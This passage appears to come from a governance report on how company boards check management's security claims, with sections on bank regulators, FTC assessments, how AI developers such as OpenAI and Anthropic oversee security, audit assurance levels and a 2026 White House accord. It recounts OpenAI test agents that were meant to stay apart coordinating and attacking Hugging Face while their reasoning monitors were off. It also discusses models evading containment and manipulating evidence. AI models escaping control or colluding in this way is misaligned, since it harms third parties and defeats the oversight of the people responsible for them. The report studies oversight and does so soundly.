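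| UK code | Nobody specific; directors should use existing internal and outside audits | Formal reports at least quarterly; a test of the incident plan yearly | Not specified | The quarterly reports, and regular talks with the security chief | Nothing under the code |

None of these regimes requires a routine check by someone the board itself hires. New York's definition of an independent audit comes closest, but the audit requirement applies only to large firms and sets no fixed interval.

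Australia's ten-day rule is unusual because it covers weaknesses that no attacker has used yet. Executives must tell the regulator if they know of a serious flaw they can't quickly repair, which makes it harder to hide the flaw from the board. The rule still depends on executives admitting that the flaw is serious.

The New York statement differs in that two named people sign it and may admit that the firm did not comply, so they never need to sign a false one. A false statement can be expensive. In 2022 the cruise company Carnival, which held New York insurance licences, agreed to pay $5 million after the department found security failures and improper certifications. If a firm's auditors tell the directors that last year's statement was wrong, the directors, unlike Marriott's, know about a possible violation of law.

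Requiring checks does not guarantee that they are done well. APRA made firms hire outside auditors to assess their compliance with CPS 234. In 2023, four years after the standard took effect, it published findings from roughly the first quarter of those assessments. Firms had not identified all their important data and systems, their testing programmes were inadequate, and internal audit had done little to review security controls.

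### Federal Trade Commission assessments

Outside finance, the US agency most likely to impose checks is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It usually does so after a breach, through a 20-year settlement that requires an outside assessment every two years. Marriott, whose directors had won their case in Delaware, accepted such a settlement in 2024 and will face these assessments until the 2040s.

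The FTC's 2025 order against GoDaddy, a web hosting company, followed accusations that it had failed to keep track of its equipment and software updates and had missed security threats. The order requires an independent assessor to identify the evidence behind each conclusion, such as documents, samples, tests and interviews, and to explain why it is sufficient. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on assertions or attestations by GoDaddy's management. The company must also give its board the written security programme, and any evaluations of it, at least once a year.

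That clause responds to years of criticism. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012, and PwC assessed its compliance. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on many of its users through a quiz app. Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied these reports, argued in 2018 that they were much weaker than audits and that assessors relied on what managers told them. Zatko told the Senate in 2022 that the FTC was letting companies grade their own homework.

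The FTC began tightening its orders around 2019, after an appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, as too vague to enforce. Besides requiring evidence, newer orders let FTC staff approve or reject the company's choice of assessor, and bar the assessor from withholding working documents from the agency by claiming privilege. But the company still finds and pays the assessor, and it usually has to send the FTC only the first report unless the agency asks for later ones.

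Some companies have complained that the FTC interferes too much. In 2023 Twitter's new owners accused FTC staff of pressing Twitter's assessor, Ernst & Young, to reach negative findings before it had finished its work. They asked a court to end the FTC's order, but the judge refused. If the accusation were true, it would be a defect, because an assessor who answers to a regulator with a case to prove can be as biased as one who answers to management.

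No public study compares companies' security before and after the stricter orders, so we don't know how well the new clause works. A board can still easily put the same clause into its own contract with an auditor or tester, and ask for a list of every finding based only on an interview.

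## How the boards of AI developers oversee security

Bank directors can look up how often their systems must be tested. Directors of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly follow rules their own companies wrote, and those rules change quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published five versions of its main safety policy between February and July 2026.

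### What executives ask directors to believe

Executives at AI developers tell their boards that the model weights are safe from a certain class of attacker, that the company would notice an employee trying to steal them, and that models under test can't escape their test environments. A false claim can hurt people outside the company, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a model that escapes a test may attack other companies.

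Some claims about model weights are specific enough to check. Anthropic (2026) lists controls that it planned in October 2024 for its more dangerous models. Employees would get access to the weights only for a limited time, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Security staff would plant fake weights as bait and watch for anyone who opened them, and outside testers would imitate a dishonest insider. Anthropic called the list non-binding, but a tester could still open one of the fake files and see whether anyone noticed.

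Claims about containment are harder to verify, because staff may see an escape without recognising it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticise OpenAI's corporate structure, compiled public details of the attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. Roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A team had noticed agents talking to one another in May but did not understand what it meant. The monitors that read the agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

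Even a candid briefing in June might therefore have reassured OpenAI's directors. A second team could have provided a useful check by examining all traffic leaving the test machines, without starting from the test team's list of permitted connections.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, provides a scale that rates a developer's security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

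| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
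| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A security chief who claims that the company meets SL3, one of RAND's security levels, is saying which kind of attacker it can withstand. RAND also recommends measures for each level, so a reviewer can check whether those for SL4, for example, exist and work. In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

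Anthropic's labels look like RAND's but mean something different. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Until May 2025, the only insiders its security standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop insiders. Anthropic published the change and called it minor. But a director who heard only that the company met ASL-3 could easily have assumed that the standard covered a skilled, disgruntled employee.

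The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It does not promise to reach that level itself, arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. Instead, it plans to do ambitious security research and keep complete logs of all critical AI development.

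This may be a reasonable policy, but it means the document contains two standards, the company's own plan and the level it recommends for everyone. When executives report that the company "meets its policy", directors need to ask which standard they mean.

Other developers have been vaguer or less ambitious. In 2025 Google DeepMind matched dangerous capabilities to recommended RAND levels from SL2 to SL4. That August xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker not working for a state. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, and the framework set no security controls for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had already rated its new model Astra critical for hacking. OpenAI had said in August that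 it would add these controls.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and its first task was to evaluate the company's safeguards within 90 days. Four directors led the committee, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its members also included five employees, among them the head of security (OpenAI, 2024). People responsible for the safeguards were therefore helping to judge them.

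After that review the committee became independent of management. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board can delay a model's release until safety concerns are addressed. The members would have regular contact with the safety and security teams, but they would be "briefed by company leadership" on the evaluations of major models. They would therefore depend on executives who had an interest in releasing a model for information about whether to delay it.

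The committee's formal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for a list of undertakings. The main ones on security, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are:

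- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives whatever its directors receive on safety and security.
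- The company must lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The chair's right to information is limited because Kolter gets the same papers as the company's directors, so he won't see anything executives leave out of them. The last undertaking could be much more valuable. The committee could use it to ask for engineers to pull permission lists and logs on its behalf, and management could not refuse merely by calling the request unreasonable.

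Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Some evidence suggests it has played one. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He added that nobody had pushed back. The dates and reasons are not public. The contract that contains the approval right is not public either, so it is unclear how broadly the company defines a "safety and security" action.

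The Hugging Face attack exposed a different limit, because the models involved were still in testing and a power to halt releases cannot stop a model from escaping before release. The committee's remit does cover how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have asked about containment. It is not publicly known whether executives told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack.

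The committee also appears to have few staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that ensured safety. The critics' report does rate OpenAI as compliant on several undertakings, including the committee's power over releases.

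Lack of money can't be what stops the nonprofit from hiring a thorough outside red team. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. If the red team cost $500,000, that would be at most 0.05% of the planned spending.

On 9 September, about two weeks after the latest events in that report, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend, and led similar research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He keeps a post at the US government's AI testing centre, where he will not take part in any model evaluations or in anything concerning OpenAI.

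Christiano joins Kolter as the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice had required a second within a year (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Christiano can also question engineers in detail about training and testing, so he is harder to satisfy with a summary. But if the two technical experts depend on briefings, they still see only what the briefers choose to include.

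In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and does not think the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

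### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, became a listed company on 19 November 2026. According to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), this gives the trust four directors and the founders three.

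Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained board seats over time. It elected one of five directors in 2023, when its lawyers described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). But Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that the share structure adopted for the listing lets the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

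The trust helps the board verify management's claims mainly because management doesn't choose most of the directors who judge them. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can't order a test of the company's servers. The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a director. A chair normally shapes the agenda, and a security chief with bad news about management might prefer to take it to someone else.

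Anthropic's listing brought two changes that help its directors check management's claims about security. First, its audit committee now has the right under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to hire advisers at the company's expense. Anthropic must have this committee even though it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements on independent directors. Second, directors can be personally liable for material falsehoods in the prospectus, unless they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the prospectus was accurate. Delaware law, by contrast, mostly lets directors rely on their officers.

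Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the prospectus warns, among other things, that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves in court, and readers learn little from them about how well current controls work. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company, due in 2027, should be more useful because, if the SEC keeps its current rule, the report will have to describe how directors learn about security risks.

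### What Anthropic's directors receive

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under its scaling policy, the company's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide whether the models can go ahead. The directors and trustees receive the report, the decision and the colleagues' criticisms only after that.

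The best part of this arrangement for a board is that directors see the criticisms. In most companies, they see a polished paper and never learn who objected to the draft. The timing is worse, because directors who receive a decision after it has been made have to reverse it if they disagree. The policy requires their approval in advance only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

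Executives sometimes hold a model back. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November Anthropic postponed its next model to build better protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay is a sign of good faith, but the executives who decided on it are the same people whose judgement directors would need to check.

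The policy has improved most on outside review. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an external review of any risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see the report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require, and they have 30 days to comment publicly. They must protect confidential details but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

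Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The board or the trust can decide that the cuts are that severe, so management can't avoid a review simply by denying that they are. The first condition may already matter. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November.

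However, reviewers mostly work by reading the report. The policy asks them to assess whether its information is sufficient and its reasoning sound, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the policy does not give them a right to inspect systems. If the report says that only a few employees can access the model weights, a reviewer can judge whether that restriction would be enough but cannot confirm that it is in place.

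Anthropic's staff may be better placed to spot a false statement, because the company gives the full report to at least 200 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 200 could recognize a false sentence about weight security, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Few companies show a board paper to that many people who could contradict it. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on every such report, substantiated or not. If a report concerns the scaling officer, at least one director receives it.

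About once a year, an outside firm also reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. A company could pass such a review by producing every report on time and with every signature, even if the reports were wrong.

Anthropic also evaluates some of its own work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with the participants' from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. An outsider could repeat the comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of one of its risk assessments by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may well catch errors that people miss, but it is hardly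 an independent reviewer.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta assign security oversight to their audit committees, each of which also handles the accounts of a very large business. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, plans for dangerous models go to councils that are part of management.

Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet (Larry Page and Sergey Brin), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), and SpaceX (Elon Musk), which took over xAI in 2026. None of these companies has a separate body that chooses its directors, as Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit do. Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives, the managers whose claims most need checking, and each can replace the directors who do the checking.

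### How the arrangements score

The table applies the six questions about a verifier's independence. "Partly" means that someone other than management has some of the power.

| Who... | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| chooses the verifier? | Not public | Partly: the trust approves reviewers of risk reports; the choice of security testers is not public | Partly: the audit committee may hire its own advisers; whether it has done so for model weights is not public |
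| sets the scope? | Partly: the committee can review any safety or security process, under a contract that is not public | Partly: the policy fixes what reviewers cover, and the trust can ask for a review | Not public |
| pays? | Partly: the nonprofit has its own money and a claim on the company's staff | Partly: the company must fund the audit committee's advisers; who pays the reviewers is not public | Partly: the company must fund the audit committee's advisers |
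| grants access? | Partly: the chair gets the directors' papers, and the nonprofit can call on employees | Partly: reviewers see nearly the whole report, but have no stated right to inspect systems | Not public |
| gets the unedited findings? | Not public | Partly: reviewers publish their own comments; what happens to penetration test reports is not public | Not public |
| can dismiss the verifier? | Not public | Not public | Not public |

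OpenAI and Anthropic have put great effort into deciding who can overrule management, but much less into how those people would learn when they should. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly tell how well such companies govern themselves because the law requires them to publish so little. Some developers may have good practices that they haven't published, which would leave blanks in the table. A developer could fill in most of the blanks in a page without helping attackers, since facts such as who receives a tester's report are not technical secrets.

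### Internal auditors for frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that developers did not appear to follow established practice in managing risk. He proposed a long-standing remedy, internal auditors who report to the board. He argued that they could find safeguards that did not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He accepted that this might not be sufficient, but thought developers should not skip such an obvious first step.

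A board that agreed with him would have to decide what its auditors cover. Most audit departments start with financial controls, which would not help here. The most useful scope would be short, covering who can read the weights, what happens when someone tries to copy them, and whether test environments are securely isolated. The auditors should also be able to examine decisions, such as closing an alert without stopping a test.

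Auditors' access needs care, because an auditor who can open everything is one more insider a thief could bribe. Auditors can do nearly all of their work with permission lists, logs and approvals, and never need to read the model weights.

Staffing may be the hardest part, because an auditor who understands how a developer trains its models could probably earn more by training them. A small permanent team that hired outside specialists for each audit would be easier to recruit but would know less about the company.

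Annual audits are too slow for a company that revises its safety policy five times in half a year. A few checks could run every week, such as comparing the list of people who can access the model weights with the list of approvals. Developers increasingly use AI models to read such records, but Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that evidence about powerful models may be unreliable because the models could manipulate it. Auditors should therefore still pull some records by hand.

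There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has internal auditors check management's security claims. OpenAI promised its company board an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain could not confirm that the committee existed. Anthropic commits to a regular "internal review" of its policy but does not say who conducts it or to whom they report. Alphabet and Meta have long had internal auditors, who may review the security of model weights without announcing it. A stock exchange listing does not guarantee an internal audit function, since Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require one.

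### What the EU code and SB 53 require

European law comes closest to requiring the kind of auditors Schuett describes. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can meet those duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. California's SB 53 is mandatory for large frontier developers.

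| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Name the attackers that security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders not working for a state, and protect the weights against them | Publish a framework describing how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders, and follow it |
| Outside checks | Independent security reviews and red-team tests, as appropriate | Describe how the company uses outside assessors, with no duty to have an audit |
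| Governance | Give oversight of the gravest risks to the board or another independent body | Describe the internal practices that ensure the company follows the framework |
| Assurance to the board | Make someone such as a head of internal audit responsible for it, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" in support | None, apart from sharing staff reports |
| Stolen weights | Report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days | Report within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
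| Penalty | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

The code's clause on assurance is the most useful text for a board in either regime. Directors can ask management to name the person responsible for assurance, then ask that person what has been tested. The words "or equivalent" and "as appropriate" are loose enough that a developer might appoint someone from the security team, but directors can read them strictly. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which gives directors a legal reason to have someone check the published framework against the company's records.

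Binding rules can also make companies more careful about what they promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both regimes. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators in the Preparedness Framework, but in the newer framework it "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers released models. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates the newer, narrower framework.

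An executive could then truthfully tell the board that OpenAI complies with its framework even if the company falls short of its stronger promises. Directors can prevent this confusion by having someone outside the security team list every security promise in both documents, the control behind each one, and the date that control was last tested. The first audit could start with promises that have no test date.

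## External audits of AI developers

Internal auditors could check those promises for the board, but customers and governments would still be relying on the company's own employees. An outside auditor could report to customers and governments as well as to the board. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed at the White House to hiring an outside auditor, but they did not specify how much the auditor may see.

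### What counts as a frontier AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed definition of these audits. In it, third-party auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

An audit can verify management's claims or measure the company against a security standard, and the two can produce different answers. If a security chief tells the board that 300 people can read the model weights, an auditor may find that the number is right but far too high. An auditor who only verified claims would pass the company. If the number were wrong, an auditor who only applied a standard might never notice that the board had been misinformed.

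The definition covers developers whose models are at most about a year behind the most capable ones, and mainly those that keep their weights private. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Brundage works for AVERI, which promotes such audits. Several other contributors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their failures, so they could gain work if auditing spreads. This is a reason to treat their estimates of auditing's benefits with some caution, but it hardly affects the part of the proposal most useful to a director, a scale that shows how little some audits can establish.

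### Four levels of assurance

AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, auditors see more and rely less on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What a clean report supports | What auditors can miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, through the interface that customers' software uses, with some safeguards switched off; written statements from the company | Standard tests of this system turned up nothing alarming | Gaps between documents and practice; systems nobody mentioned; any deliberate concealment | Already |
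| AAL-2, moderate | Months | More of the models' raw output; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | The company does what its documents describe, in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The company's claims are very likely true | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
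| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; the hardware itself; surprise inspections by several separately chosen teams | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised chips | Perhaps late 2027 |

The two later dates were based on the assumption that heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

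Suppose a security chief claims that the company stores its model weights in nine places and that only 52 accounts can read them. In an AAL-1 audit, the company puts the claim in writing and the auditor largely accepts it, because she spends most of her few weeks testing what the model can do. In an AAL-2 audit, she pulls the permission lists from some of the nine places and asks engineers how they get access in practice. In an AAL-3 audit, she can also search for a tenth place, and she sees new grants of access as they happen. In an AAL-4 audit, she assumes that someone may have edited the lists, so she compares them with records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and she makes unannounced visits.

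The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most to directors. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness, cherry-picked test results and rules that nobody follows, which covers many of the cases where executives are mistaken or have softened bad news. But auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so even a clean report can't settle a board's suspicion that executives are hiding a problem.

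Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors in 2026 probably could not deliver more than that. Even if every developer followed this advice, directors would still need staff warnings and other sources to learn about deliberate concealment.

### Where practice stood

In January 2026, the best outside assessments of AI models were at about AAL-1, which would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other industries. Developers negotiated a separate, confidential contract with each assessor, and some assessors were never publicly named. Developers could also influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the assessor published.

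Outside testing had still been useful. Government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. OpenAI had published excerpts from its agreements with testers, and the AI Evaluator Forum had issued a baseline standard, AEF-1, under which assessors disclose their conflicts of interest. Later in 2026, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review how the company monitors its AI agents, showing that a developer can grant an outsider deep access when it chooses to.

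A company that chooses which assessments to publish can get a clean report without anyone behaving dishonestly. Suppose a system has a serious flaw that a competent assessor would find 80% of the time. If the company commissions one assessment and publishes the result, the report has a 20% chance of being clean. If it commissions three from assessors who work separately and publishes only the best, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8^3). Directors can guard against this by asking for a list of every assessment the company commissioned, including those that ended early or stayed private.

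### Auditing the company and not just the product

An auditor's conclusion about one system can be true but misleading when applied to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

A developer runs many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If auditors examine only the public model, they may be examining the best-behaved one. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so an audit of only the public models would have missed them.

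Systems also change after the audit. If an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, last month's conclusion may be wrong even though the model is the same. A system can also be unsafe even if each part is safe on its own. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but do harm when software chains together dozens of its actions.

A company may defend its customer-facing service well while leaving its model weights and research code exposed, and thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Companies usually hire penetration testers separately from the firm that evaluates their models, so the lead auditor needs to see the testers' findings too. Otherwise, each firm may assume that the other has checked the weights.

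Audit conclusions become outdated at different rates, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest. Each conclusion would also lapse if its stated conditions stopped being true. A condition such as "valid until the company adds a storage site for weights" is more useful to a board than an expiry date, because directors then know which news should prompt them to call the auditor.

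### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

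*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes much of the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies set no dates in September, but in early December they agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates.

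| What each company promised in September | What it added in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems | A roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 |
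| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| An independent board committee that oversees, and receives reports from, the control teams and the internal and external auditors | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January |

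The AI developers' promises are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the promises, which Trump described as "morally binding."

### Reading the commitment as a director

The committee is the most useful part for a board. Duball describes its job as reviewing internal progress reports, but under the signed text the auditors also report to it, so independent directors would hear from an outsider directly. The word "reports" is vague, however, and an executive could satisfy the requirement with a four-page summary of a two-hundred-page audit.

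The controls in the commitment concern what models can do and whether they break into other people's systems, not whether the weights are protected from theft. The internal team and the outside auditor check the same controls, so the auditor could meet every requirement of the commitment without finding out who can copy the weights. A committee that wants to know this has to add it to the scope of the audit.

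The wording "operating as intended" also lets the company define what its controls should do. If OpenAI had never meant to run its reasoning monitors on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, an auditor using this wording could truthfully report that the monitoring was operating as intended, even though the monitors were off. Directors need an opinion on whether the controls are good enough, which requires a standard from outside the company.

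The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is similarly broad. It would include a firm that did only an AAL-1 assessment, such as testing a model from outside for three weeks.

The December dates create another difficulty because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are in place, and the committee may not meet until after the hiring. Management could therefore choose the auditor, agree the scope and sign the contract before the directors who are supposed to oversee the work have discussed it. To avoid this problem at listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives the choice of financial auditor to the audit committee. A board can have an existing committee of independent directors approve the auditor and the contract before anyone signs.

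The way auditors are paid remains a weakness. Brundage and colleagues wanted the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors independently of the companies they audit. Instead, the companies are due to hire their own auditors by then, under the same arrangement that produced many false pollution readings in Gujarat.

### Self-policing and its critics

Supporters of the accord see it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start", and the text leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law later. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

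Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Koch and his fellow whistleblower advocates also object to self-policing.

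The critics are right about incentives, because the accord has no announced penalty if a company's auditor finds a serious failure and the directors do nothing. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps, so much of the accord may change little.

The public can't rely on an audit if the company chose the auditor, set the scope and kept the report. This objection is weaker for directors, because a board committee can do all three itself and get a useful report, whether or not the public trusts it. Most of what the critics want would still help directors. For example, a legal duty to fix what the auditor finds would strengthen their position against a chief executive who wants to wait.

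Government oversight also raises questions about independence. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation doesn't show that anyone received favourable treatment. But a director would want to know about such a tie between a company and its auditor, and the same disclosure is reasonable for a company and its government overseers.

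### Who checks the auditors

Congress dealt with lenient auditors of company accounts partly by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that would write auditing standards, certify auditors, examine the quality of their audits and withdraw credentials from those who do poor work. They think governments should set the minimum requirements but private firms should do the audits, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models.

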